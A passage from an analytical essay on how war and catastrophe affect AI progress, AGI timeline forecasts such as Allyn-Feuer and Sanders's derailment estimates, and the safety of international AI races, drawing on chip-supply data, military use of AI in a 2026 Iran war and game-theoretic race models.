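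Banks, payment services and other businesses lost access to their systems, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. The reported outages affected everyday online services, not the training of leading AI models, most of which takes place in the United States. It is less clear how far the war delayed Gulf governments' plans for some of the world's largest AI data centres. Investors now have to allow for the cost of air defence and insurance, so the attacks may affect where companies build more than how much compute they have in total.

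### Claude in the Maven system

The American military used AI heavily in the same war. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed it into the Maven Smart System, and in late 2024 the system gained access to Claude, the language model made by Anthropic. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how commanders could use the combination:

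1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield.
2. Officers ask for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance.
3. The system suggests which unit should attack a target, with which weapons and from which direction.
4. An officer is supposed to review each target before anyone orders a strike.
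5. After the attack, the system goes through the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly all of the first day's 1,000 targets. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post, reports only that the system suggested hundreds, which is the safer claim. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people could now do target identification that had taken 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

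The targeting was faster but still unreliable. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI contributed.

The war increased military use of AI. Pentagon users processed 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. By September, staff were also using Maven for logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). However, the Pentagon had ordered faster adoption in January, before the war, so some of the increase would have come anyway. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the department's employees were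 using AI.

Anthropic had built Claude largely for civilian customers, and the military connected the finished product to its own data, so this use does not show that the war improved the model. The Army had paid for ENIAC when nobody else would, and businesses benefited later. With AI models, commercial demand came first and was far larger than military demand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that outside developers were putting 6 billion tokens a minute through its systems. At that rate, those systems would process the Pentagon's daily token total in less than four minutes.

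### The jump in OpenAI's training results

AI developers made unusually fast progress in the same months, by at least one measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called *pretraining*, and the *loss* measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25% after "I really like", its score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 1.39. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average score over a long text.

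In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of models released since 2022, all tested on OpenAI code kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

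The war began on the last day of the month in which the two lines meet, but models take months to train, so OpenAI must have started training those it released in February and March before the first strike. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, and larger training runs followed. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter does not claim to have proved this explanation, but it fits the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the gains began with GPT-5.3.

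How much AI in general sped up in February is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note, explains that two broader indexes of model capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) cautions that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small.

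Broader measures of AI progress sped up before the Iran war. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI links the 2024 change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although one of its four measures shows no acceleration. The war could have caused the 2026 jump only if OpenAI had gained chips, people or ideas from it within weeks, and nobody has identified any such gain.

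### Progress at a distance from the fighting

The timing is better evidence against the opposite claim, that a major war must halt AI, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. In 2026, a regional war shut off nearly a third of the world's helium supply, closed a main shipping route and knocked out data centres, but the leading developers still improved their models quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title in November, nearly nine months after the war began.

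AI may still have advanced less than it would have in peacetime. Part of any loss would take time to appear, because chips made during the shortage reach data centres months later, and the models trained on them are finished later still. TSMC's results make a large hidden loss unlikely, but the models of 2027 will be a better test than those of 2026.

Since 2020, no enemy has bombed a leading AI laboratory or one of the factories that make its chips. Taiwan's chipmakers could replace Qatari helium with American helium because their plants were intact and ships could still reach them. A war over Taiwan could damage the plants and cut off shipping at the same time.

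## Forecasts that treat catastrophe as a delay

AI developers kept their supply of chips during the Iran war because the fighting never reached Taiwan. Most forecasters who have tried to estimate how a worse war would affect the date of AGI expect a delay. No war has ever cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so these estimates rest on judgement, and the way a forecaster combines the judgements can determine the result.

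In a 2023 essay, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that *transformative AGI* would arrive by 2043, and they were unusually explicit about their method. They used a demanding definition from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy: AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They set out ten conditions for its arrival and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones held. *Derailment* means that an event delays AGI past 2043.

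| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
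| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1.1%, the last five to about 38%, and all ten to 0.4%.

### How the 0.4% has aged

The total is now of historical interest, because AI has moved faster than several of these conditions allowed for. The 16% for running costs lowered the total most. It came from estimating the brain's computing power at roughly a million arithmetic operations per synapse event, then asking whether computers could supply that much for $25 an hour. In the forum discussion, one critic objected that, by this measure, matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had ever used, yet computers already matched people on many visual tasks. Another pointed out that GPT-4 could write for far less than $25 an hour. Both objections look stronger now that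 language models do much more paid work than in 2023.

Other forecasts based on the brain also turned out too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the growth of available compute with several guesses at how much AGI would need. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year.

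The condition on chips and power also looks much more likely than 46%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow a thousandfold in about six years, though nobody knows whether factories and power stations can keep up that long.

The doubt about robots has held up best. The paper argued that if existing robot bodies were good enough for most jobs, employers would already be paying people abroad $1 an hour to operate them remotely, and hardly any employer was. Better language models do not answer that argument, but it matters less to anyone who defines AGI by intellectual work alone, as most people in the current debate do.

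### How war, pandemic and depression enter the sum

The derailment conditions are, in effect, Chalmers's defeaters with numbers attached. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war before 2043 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would push AGI past the date at 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it. For depressions they started from about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and assumed that roughly half would cause derailment, which leaves 95%. With 90% for pandemics, the three together come to:

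0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60

These odds count only the most severe wars, pandemics and depressions, because the paper predicts that most would not change when AGI would arrive. Sanders later said the forecast combines the chance of developing AGI if nothing derails it with the chance of derailment in a world otherwise on track.

This step hardly mattered when the first five conditions came to 1.1%, since it subtracted less than half a percentage point. For someone who thinks AGI by 2043 is 80% likely without a catastrophe, the same multiplier would subtract 32 points. But the multiplier should then be closer to 1 because, as the paper acknowledges, if AGI would otherwise arrive early, a delay of a few years would still not push it past 2043.

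An invasion of Taiwan was their main worry. They expected it to cut TSMC's output for AI drastically for many years, and TSMC made all the most advanced AI chips. When a reader objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind and had recently made Nvidia's leading processors, the authors replied that switching would still take a handful of years:

1. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's production lines, and Samsung would have to get out of contracts with other customers.
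2. Engineers would have to redesign the chips to suit Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and fix early manufacturing faults.
3. Samsung would have to build more factories, because TSMC's other customers, such as Apple, would want the same lines.
4. Investors might hesitate to pay for those factories while they could not tell whether the war would spread or end.

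They added that by 2035 Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, in which case it would have nowhere to move its orders.

Another critic found an inconsistency. The fifth condition assumes a massive increase in chip production, after which Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips. Sanders called this a great criticism and said their odds of a Taiwan derailment were perhaps too high because they had relied too heavily on the present distribution of factories.

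The authors also thought that progress towards AGI would itself raise the risk of war. Whether it does depends on what governments believe. Lawfare calls it debatable whether Xi Jinping and China's other top leaders think AGI is imminent. If they don't, an invasion could still happen for reasons unrelated to AI, but its likelihood would not rise much as the models improved.

### No term for a war that helps

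The most damaging objection to the essay is that it includes a factor for war delaying AGI but none for war hastening it. A forecaster could in principle include such speedups in the conditions on algorithms or chips, but the critic who raised the problem doubted that the essay's estimates did so. A method that counts delays separately and leaves speedups to be included in other factors will tend to produce low estimates.

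When asked for the odds that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, the critic said maybe 20%. The estimate was higher if the war started by about 2030 and near zero if it started in 2041, because a late war would leave no time to build what the emergency money had paid for. So even this critic thought an invasion would probably not help. But the 20% doesn't measure how much an invasion might help, and a large gain in a few cases could offset small losses in many.

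Another reader proposed adding a chance of "rerailment", in which an extreme event puts delayed AGI development back on schedule. The reader suggested an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, an expensive early AGI that makes crucial scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. Giving each a 5% chance raises the essay's total from 0.4% to about 14%. The race alone would raise it to about 5%. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was "very reasonable" and led to "much higher numbers".

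The 5% figures were only placeholders. The reader who offered them acknowledged that if AGI by 2043 is as unlikely as the authors thought, most scenarios in which it comes later miss the date by decades, and a race would have to save a great deal of time for AGI to arrive by 2043. But even 1% for each event would bring the total above 3%, so the conclusion that AGI was less than 1% likely depended on leaving these events out almost entirely.

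Another critic questioned whether war belonged in a list of conditions. The critic read the 70% as the forecast after thinking about war divided by the forecast before, and thought an honest list would also include considerations that raise the forecast. The same critic thought that disruptions usually slow technology down, but that they also raise very small probabilities by making the future less predictable. Both points seem right, so the prospect of a catastrophe could lower an 80% forecast but raise a 1% forecast.

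One critic objected to the depression estimate on more empirical grounds, finding no slowdown after financial crises in scientific papers, patents, numbers of researchers, the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. The critic guessed that one severe crisis in ten would derail AGI, rather than one in two, and thought that a world with AI good enough to automate a fifth of all work would be less prone to depressions. Using one in ten would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by depression from 95% to 99%, but would raise the combined chance for war, pandemic and depression only from 60% to 62%.

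The forecasters agreed that AI would be immensely valuable well before it met their definition, but replied that cheap AI labour would not transform research by itself. Researchers would still need processors for their experiments, and capital would become the limit. If they are right, that is a reason to take depressions more seriously. The critic had also accepted that investment might start to matter once leading models became extremely expensive, as they since have.

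### How much help would cancel the harm

A simple calculation shows how large the missing term would have to be. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let *p* be the chance of AGI by some date without a war. Suppose war derails 75% of the worlds in which AGI would have been on time, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for severe wars, and brings forward a share *s* of the worlds in which it would have been late. The chance of AGI by the date is then:

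0.25*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)

War leaves the chance unchanged if this equals *p*, which happens when:

*s* = 0.75*p* / (1 − *p*)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a milder war that derails only 17% of the on-time worlds.

| Chance of AGI by the date without war | Share of late worlds a severe war must bring forward to be neutral | Share for the milder war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
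| 50% | 75% | 17% |
| 80% | Impossible | About 68% |

When *p* is 80%, the formula for the severe war gives 300%. Even if the war brought AGI forward to the date in every late world, the chance of AGI by then would be only 0.2 + 0.2 = 40%, half the peacetime chance. With 75% derailment, acceleration cannot make up the loss once *p* is above about 57%.

The nearer AGI seems, the less a war can improve the odds of meeting a fixed date, because there are more on-time worlds to lose and fewer late ones to gain. At the paper's 1.1%, a severe war would have been neutral if it had brought forward just 0.8% of the late worlds, so leaving out the benefits was a serious omission. People who now expect AGI within a decade or so can leave them out with much less risk of misjudging the direction of a war's effect.

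The result depends heavily on the 75%, which in turn depends on how long the war delays AGI and how long before the deadline AGI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose that, in the worlds where AGI would have met the deadline, it was equally likely to arrive at any time in the last ten years before it. A delay of 20 months would make AGI miss the deadline in 17% of those worlds, and a delay of five years would do so in half. Reaching 75% would take a delay of seven and a half years. The authors suggested in the discussion that losing TSMC might have a 50–50 chance of pushing AGI past 2043 if it was due in the final five or ten years. Their 75% covers severe wars in general, some of which would destroy much more than chip factories.

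A forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2043 also leaves out some of the ways war could speed it up. If a war brought AGI forward from 2035 to 2032, the forecast would not reflect the change, because both dates fall before 2043.

### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

Newer forecasts focus more on when a war might start. After the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a new model in December 2025, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticized AI forecasts for usually assuming that any conflict with China would be about AI. With one forecaster's median settings, the model put the automation of programming in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. China might well invade Taiwan before then for reasons unrelated to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, replied that these dates gave a misleading picture of the team's views, since his own were earlier.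 If he is right, a war at the end of the decade could come too late to delay AGI.

Forecasters disagree about the odds of an invasion. The essay cites bettors on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. They gave 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. By April 2026, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35%. But McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* reports that about 800 forecasters gave the same 37% for a whole decade, and that McGuire preferred 25%. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the danger falls before 2030 or if opinion changed between the forecasts. According to The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?*, American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. The article also cites a view that events in the Middle East could make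 an attack later in the decade more likely.

Estimates of the damage vary even more. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If AGI would otherwise come after the invasion, a 35% chance of a 20-month delay pushes back its expected date by seven months, and the same chance of a 15-year delay pushes it back by more than five years. Better estimates of how quickly chipmakers could recover would therefore improve the forecast more than better estimates of the probability of war. A reply to the essay points out that TSMC's factory in Arizona is already running, which should make the loss smaller than analysts expected in 2022.

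Chips already in data centres would keep working, and researchers could go on improving algorithms and data, but AI developers would lose growth in compute. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 scenario that imagines Taiwan's destruction in March or November 2026, assumes that the world's production of compute multiplies by 2.25 a year and AI's share of it by 1.5, so the compute produced for AI multiplies by about 3.4 a year. If that growth stopped for 20 months, AI developers would end up with less than a seventh of the compute they would otherwise have had.

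Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* was set up to weigh the disruption of chip supply against a boost from military research. In December 2025 it gave an 18% chance of shorter timelines, close to the forum critic's 20%. But the market is small, and it would resolve based on whether a forecast of AGI's date moved after war broke out, which could happen even if the forecasters were wrong about the war's effect. One participant argued that the war would probably be too short for extra research to outweigh the disruption of chip supply.

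McGuire and Ottinger expect a war to create strong incentives to fast-track AI. They put the chance of a nuclear war over Taiwan at only about 0.9%, based on a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting then turns nuclear. If that is roughly right, most of the danger to AI timelines comes from conventional war, in which both governments would survive and might want AI badly but would be short of chips. More money cannot quickly replace TSMC's factories and engineers, so the forecasters who expect an invasion of Taiwan to delay AGI are probably right, even though the 2023 method assumed that answer. Their case is much weaker for a war that doesn't involve Taiwan, such as the Iran war.

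### Who would lead after a world war

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, written during the Iran war, describes a scenario in which that conflict and the war in Ukraine merge with a war over Taiwan. China gains control of the island, economic warfare bursts America's AI investment bubble, and China's AI industry becomes the world's strongest by 2030 or earlier. The author presents this as one possible future and gives it no probability.

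In this scenario, China could take the lead by slowing down less than the United States, without AGI arriving any sooner. Even that is uncertain, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might keep its advantage by ending chip sales to China, cracking down on smuggling and relying on Intel and the Arizona factory. It also considers a settlement before any full-scale war, in which Washington relaxes its export controls or lets China use Taiwanese production. Such a settlement could speed up Chinese AI without the loss of any factory.

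One reply to the world-war scenario argues that if the two countries ended up with about equal compute, neither would have a large enough lead to slow down for safety. Another reply expects both to fall behind. China manufactures much of what the United States buys, so a halt in trade could cause an economic crisis in both countries, and cyberattacks or electromagnetic weapons could disable their power grids. In that case money, electricity and chips would run short together, and even a government determined to build AGI could make little progress until it had restored them.

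## Arguments and models on whether catastrophe makes AI development less careful

A war that delayed AGI could still make it more dangerous if the people who eventually built it were in a greater hurry or trusted their rivals less. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not cover this risk. Researchers have studied it mainly through mathematical models of rival developers and essays that argue from history.

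### Tomasik's chain from catastrophe to an AGI race

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, set out the pessimistic case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He set aside disasters that kill everyone and asked what the survivors of a lesser one would do. His argument is a chain:

1. A pandemic, a financial collapse or an environmental disaster disrupts societies and makes war more likely.
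2. War brings heavy public investment in technology, a willingness to take risks in order to be first, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult.
3. Governments in that position race to build whatever AGI they can get to work.
4. An AGI built in such a race is likely to cause more suffering than one that countries develop slowly and by agreement.

The first link, from catastrophe to war, has the least evidence. Tomasik cites a 2008 survey of experts whose median estimates included a 60% chance of a natural pandemic killing over a million people and a 30% chance of a nuclear war doing so, but these figures don't measure how often disasters lead to wars. The historical evidence is mixed. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, but neither the 1918 influenza nor Covid-19 led to war between the great powers. The link is plausible for an economic collapse and weak for a pandemic.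 The argument doesn't need this link if the catastrophe is itself a war.

For the second link, Tomasik lists the countries that began nuclear weapons programmes and the conflicts that prompted them: the Second World War, the Cold War, India's conflict with China, Pakistan's with India and Israel's with its neighbours. The list leaves out countries that fought wars without starting such a programme, so it cannot show how often war leads to one. The historical evidence is also stronger for some of the link's three effects than for others. Hostility certainly outlasts war, as it did in the scientific boycott of Germany. The effect on funding is less certain, since the German army considered the bomb in 1942 and decided not to pay for it. Appetite for risk varied even between two urgent American vaccine programmes.

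On the third link, a war could make less difference than it seemed in 2013, because companies are already racing in peacetime and a war would intensify that race rather than start one. Tomasik had expected governments to build AGI or at least control it, because he thought no military would let such a threat to national security go ahead unrestrained.

The effect also gets smaller with each step in a chain like this. Suppose a catastrophe raises the chance of a great-power war by 10 percentage points, and half of such wars lead to a reckless race that would not have happened otherwise. The catastrophe then adds five points to the chance of a reckless race. That is still a lot if the race could end in disaster, but much less than "catastrophe leads to a race" suggests.

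Tomasik gave several reasons why his conclusion might be wrong. A severe disaster could slow technology down and leave more time to think about its risks, though he noted that prosperity also gives people time to think, and he called the net effect very unclear. Disasters could also unite people against a common enemy. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp made peace when they had to solve a shared problem. Wars can also produce new institutions, as the Second World War produced the United Nations. But Tomasik generally thought it more common for one conflict to lead to another, and pointed out that the Second World War would not have happened without the First. The United Nations is also weak evidence for optimism, because a nuclear arms race began within a few years of its founding.

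In July 2015 Tomasik added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to prevent catastrophes other than those from AGI, because some of those catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, seemed to carry a real chance of extinction. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, extinction has the advantage of preventing future suffering. Most people would reject that reasoning. The note changes his recommendation but does not retract his argument linking catastrophe to war and war to a hasty AGI race.

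*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers rough guesses that a superintelligent AI built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those guesses, a war that delayed superintelligence by five years would reduce the risk by about five points, provided the research continued. The essay also warns that war between major powers could make coordination much harder and competition fiercer. If those effects added more than five points to the risk, they would outweigh the benefit of the delay. Nobody can measure either quantity, but comparing them is the right way to judge the war's net effect on the risk.

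### Slower growth and research after a disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, raised a related question in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky thought that friendly AI would need a long series of insights, each building on the last, whereas many teams working in parallel with plenty of computing power could build an unfriendly one. In his view, slower growth would hold back the parallel work more and so give careful researchers time.

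The commenter Wei Dai illustrated the point with invented figures. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and one on the second. People have 100 years to change course before unfriendly AI arrives if the economy doesn't grow, but about 35 if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year.

Yudkowsky's argument is about slow growth in general. In the discussion, Rob Bensinger objected that a slowdown caused by a disaster might have quite different effects. He suspected that most catastrophes short of extinction would do the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted, because people plan further ahead and assess risks more carefully when they feel less threatened. He wrote that AI research after an apocalypse might be more "militarized, centralized, short-sighted, and philosophically unsophisticated", which could even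 bring unfriendly AI sooner. Another commenter, Kawoomba, gave the milder example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow economic growth but strongly speed up research with military uses.

Bensinger then offered two arguments against his own view. One was that a disaster that spared a society's intellectual elite would make that elite more alert to extreme risks, especially if AI had caused it. This is plausible if people blame the technology for the disaster. After a war, though, they are more likely to blame the enemy and may conclude that they should have armed sooner. After a pandemic, they might learn a lot about laboratories but very little about AI.

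He also argued that a catastrophe would probably favour strong and relatively undemocratic leaders, and that it is easier to explain AI risk to a few dictators than to many voters. That may well be true, but a small group is also easier to persuade that the risk is small. Vannevar Bush and his colleagues had to convince only one president to build the atomic bomb, and they did so partly with an overoptimistic British report. Concentrated power makes policy depend more on who reaches the ruler first, which could lead to more caution or less.

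### A race between two teams

A *race model* is a mathematical model in which rival developers trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposes one in which each team has some capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

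Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. How careful the leader can afford to be depends on what the trailing team would do:

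1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the trailing team, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The trailing team therefore holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

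The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses the highest level that keeps the other team back:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a war raises enmity to 0.9 but doesn't change the lead, safety drops to 0.33 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Tomasik worries about this kind of effect. But if the war also sets the trailing team back so far that the lead grows to 0.9, the leader can take every precaution and the risk disappears, even though enmity is still 0.9. If the war damages the leader instead and cuts its lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster is 89%.

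In the model, war can therefore make development either more or less careful. As long as some risk remains, war reduces it only if the lead grows by a larger factor than enmity does. If enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.9, for example, a lead of 0.3 has to grow to 0.675 to keep the chance of disaster at 25%.

War could also change how many teams there are and what they know. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.9. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average chance of disaster of 63% when all capabilities are public and 65% when each team knows only its own, so secrecy hardly matters in this example. The risk falls to 44% when neither team knows its own capability or the other's, because neither can tell that the race is close. With five teams that are equally uninformed, it is 78%. A war that led allies to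 merge their programmes, as Britain and the United States did with the atomic bomb, could therefore make the race safer by reducing the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Real governments may come close to that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

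### Luck and the desperate loser

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number *m*, called decisiveness. When *m* is very large, the results match those of the original model. When *m* is 5, a team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 82% of the time.

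The table compares the two versions with public capabilities. The last column comes from solving the later model's equations for *m* = 5.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Disaster if the higher score always wins | Disaster with luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% | 3% |
| War raises enmity only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 67% | 50% |
| War also cripples the trailing team | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 15% |
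| War also damages the leader | 0.1 | 0.9 | 89% | 55% |

Adding luck makes all but one of these situations safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory and teams have less reason to do it. It also reverses the most hopeful result. In the original model, a war that raises enmity and cripples the trailing team lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to zero. With luck, the same war raises it from 3% to 15%, because the weaker team still wins about a fifth of the time, having taken few precautions. Nobody knows the right value of *m* for AI, but a model in which the stronger side cannot lose is surely too simple.

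Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that whether openness makes a race safer depends on the role of luck. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Openness can show teams that they are far apart, which leads them to relax, or that they are close, which leads them to rush. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by running hazardous tests, because each team then benefits less from its own care. This seems closer to AI than a race in which only the winner's system can do harm.

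Their results also bear on Bensinger's argument about dictators. If autocrats mind disasters less than democratic leaders do, an autocracy takes less care, and a democracy racing against it also takes fewer precautions. The premise about autocrats comes from research on how governments treat casualties in war, and whether it holds for AI is an open question.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a wider lead can increase the danger. In its model, states decide when to deploy a technology and can wait until they have learned how to make it safer. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning and doesn't gamble. But when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version early because it has no better way to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. A war that sets a hostile rival back without knocking it out of the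 race could therefore be worse than one that leaves the two sides level, whereas in the original model any increase in the lead helps. Since wars seldom destroy exactly as much as planned, this is a serious objection to counting on a war to reduce risk by crippling a rival.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. This is the kind of behaviour that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model predicts, so the experiment gives the model some support, though people playing a game may act differently from governments.

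### Does a bigger disaster frighten anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a race for AGI, the size of the possible disaster has no effect on the decision to wait or deploy. If so, a catastrophe would not make countries more cautious just by making them more afraid of the next one. Suppose any AGI deployed today has a 20% chance of causing a disaster of size *D*, and a country expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy. The country then faces an expected loss of 0.2*D* whether it waits or deploys. Doubling *D* doubles the expected loss from both choices, so it gives the country no new reason to wait.

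The result depends on the assumption that restraint doesn't reduce the danger. If waiting would lower the chance of disaster to 10%, the country would be comparing 0.1*D* with 0.2*D*, and a larger *D* would be a good reason to wait. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a team's own precautions do reduce the danger, and in their model a worse disaster makes everyone more careful. The disagreement is about whether a frightened government believes its restraint would make any difference. After a war it would have less reason to believe this, because it would trust its rival less and probably know less about what the rival was doing. The main weakness in Bensinger's first counter-argument is therefore that survivors could be much more afraid of AI and still build it in a hurry.

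*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a harsher version in which each country's security equals its own capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". Because safety work slows capability, both countries do too little of it. But the formula includes no benefit from safety, so a country would neglect it even if the coefficient were zero. The paper justifies leaving safety out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while the danger from badly aligned AI lies in the future. This argument is more persuasive than the formula, and war would sharpen the contrast between the two dangers.

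Other recent models allow developers to stop, and in some of them they do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It gives a country that races a safety level of 0.85, and a country that loses safely a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. In a simple case, there are two equal countries, and one that breaks the moratorium is certain to win. Breaking it is worth 0.85 and keeping it is worth 1 − *W*/2, so both countries keep it if *W* is at most 0.3. If a war raised *W* to 0.9, keeping it would be worth only 0.55, and the moratorium would collapse. On this reasoning, a catastrophe might do more harm by ending a working agreement than by speeding up a race.

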